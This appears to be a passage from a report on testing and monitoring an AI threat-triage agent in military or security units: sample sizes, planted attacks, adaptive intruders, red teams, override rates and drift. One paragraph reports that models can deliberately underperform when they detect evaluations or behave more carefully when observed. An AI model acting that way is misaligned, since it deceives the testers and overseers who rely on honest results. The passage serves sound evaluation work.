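Only real threats count when testing a limit on misses. A network with a million events a day produces 3,000 harmless ones in under five minutes, so a unit can measure false alarms quickly while knowing almost nothing about misses. The test takes 300 days only if somebody eventually discovers every miss. If investigators find only half of them, it takes 600 days, and by then the agent, the network and the attackers' methods will all have changed.

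A miss rate of one in 1,000 may be the wrong standard, though. If the analysts who now do the job miss 10% of threats, the agent can be shown to miss a smaller share by catching 29 threats without a miss, a test that takes three days. That would justify a trial on cases where errors do little harm and can be reversed, but not removing people from decisions where a single miss could be disastrous.

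Each error during a test increases the number of trials needed to show that a system is reliable enough. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5%, with 90% confidence, takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the numbers are about 3,000, 4,700 and 6,300. A unit should fix the length of its test beforehand, because extending it after errors makes an unreliable system more likely to pass. If the unit plans for 3,000 cases and extends the test to the next number after each error, up to twice, a system whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of passing instead of 5%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a method that lets testers check the results repeatedly as they go. It tracks an upper bound on the chance that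 the next case will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen, and testers can stop once that bound is low enough.

Requiring an error-free test also rejects many good systems. An agent that makes one error in 2,000 cases on average, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a mistake. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends planning for both risks, passing a bad system and failing a good one. To give that agent an 80% chance of passing while limiting a bad agent's chance to 5%, a unit would need about 20,000 cases and would have to allow about 12 errors. At 10 threats a day, the test would take more than five years.

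All these figures hold only if the test cases are independent. In one of the triage tests described earlier, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning. An agent that recognises one kind of scan will get nearly all of its alerts right, so 220 correct answers may provide little more evidence than two. A unit should therefore count separate attacks rather than alerts, which makes the test longer still.

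### Planted attacks and an enemy who adapts

Waiting 300 days is impractical, so testers can plant harmless imitation attacks in live traffic. At 100 a day, they would reach 3,000 in a month. But the results then apply only to attacks like the planted ones. If a fifth of real attacks use methods the testers never thought of, and the agent misses half of those, it misses 10% of real attacks overall, even if it catches every planted one.

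Simulation has the same limit. Probasco and colleagues point out that simulated data are only as useful as they are realistic, and realism is easier to achieve for missiles and ships than for people's decisions. A simulator can generate a million radar images of a known missile launcher in different weather, but it can't show the launcher under a disguise that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

An adaptive enemy weakens the inference further, because the 3/n limit assumes that future cases will resemble the tested ones. An intruder will look for a method that gets past the agent and then keep using it, so the miss rate may jump from below 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change in the software. The limit would still be correct for the attacks in the test, but the intruder would no longer be using them.

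Skilled testers who try to beat the system can provide better evidence than thousands of ordinary cases. Kaur imagines a test team that succeeds nine times in ten against an unsafe system and once in ten against a safe one. If the team fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall ninefold. If an unsafe system fails on one ordinary case in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, it would take about 4,400 ordinary cases without a failure to lower the odds as much. The team's success rates are invented, and a real team would have to measure its own on systems whose weaknesses it already knew. A team that beats every system, or none, provides almost no information about which ones are safe.

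The agent may also detect that it is being tested. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations they detect, and an agent might also act more carefully when there are signs that it is being observed. Planted attacks should therefore arrive through the same channels as real ones and carry no label the agent can read. Testers also need to replace them regularly, because an agent retrained on earlier test attacks will score well on those without necessarily getting better at finding new ones.

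No test can establish how often an unknown method will succeed, so the unit also has to limit the damage a successful one can do. An agent that can disconnect 20 laptops an hour is acceptable on much weaker evidence than one that can disconnect every server on a base.

### What to watch in service

Once the system is in use, the easiest figure to collect is the override rate, the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject, but it is easy to misread. If reviewers override 2% of recommendations, the system may be right 98% of the time and the reviewers may be catching every mistake. The same rate would result if the system were right 90% of the time and reviewers caught only one mistake in five, which would leave eight wrong decisions in every hundred. A high rate may come from reviewers who distrust the system and reject its correct recommendations.

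Time per review can help distinguish these situations, but the average can be misleading. A reviewer who spends five seconds on each of 90 cases and ten minutes on each of the other ten averages about a minute. That reviewer may have sensibly concentrated on the hard cases, or may have approved 90 without reading them and left the others open while doing something else. A log of the evidence each reviewer opened is more useful. Setting a minimum time is probably a mistake, since a reviewer can wait 30 seconds without paying attention.

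Planted errors are useful for training and are also the most direct measure of reviewers' attention. They need a safeguard so that any that reviewers miss don't take effect. Results from a small number of planted errors are imprecise. Catching 18 of 20 suggests a 90% detection rate, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. If one case in 200 is a planted error and an analyst reviews 100 cases a day, collecting 20 takes 40 working days. Planting more would speed this up, but might make reviewers more suspicious than in normal work. Crude errors also make reviewers seem more attentive than they are, because someone who spots a truck labelled as a ship may still miss a school labelled as a barracks.

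Drift is a change over time in the data the system receives or in how well it performs. Software can monitor the data by comparing this month's scores, sensors or types of event with those in the test, and raise an alarm when they differ. The cause may be harmless, such as an update that every laptop has just received. A more dangerous change may raise no alarm, because the correct answer can change while the data look the same, for example when a barracks becomes a hostel. A unit therefore has to keep collecting new information about a sample of cases that appear normal.

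These measures depend on the people as well as the software. CSET recommends formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations and regular certification of whole units. Probasco and colleagues single out the training programme at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader. *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports a broader training effort. General knowledge of AI is useful, but it doesn't show that an analyst can spot a particular detector's mistakes. A unit's certificate should lapse when the software version changes or many of the unit's reviewers leave, because the unit was tested with different software or people.

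CSET would also give each unit a responsible AI officer to record flaws, user mistakes and harm, as safety officers record accidents. Pooling these records across units could help with the shortage of test cases. A unit that has seen 300 threats without a miss can rule out only a miss rate above about 1%. Ten such units together could rule out a rate above about 0.1%, provided they run the same version in similar conditions and record their misses honestly. Officers may leave out a miss if they expect to lose a useful tool or a promotion for reporting it.
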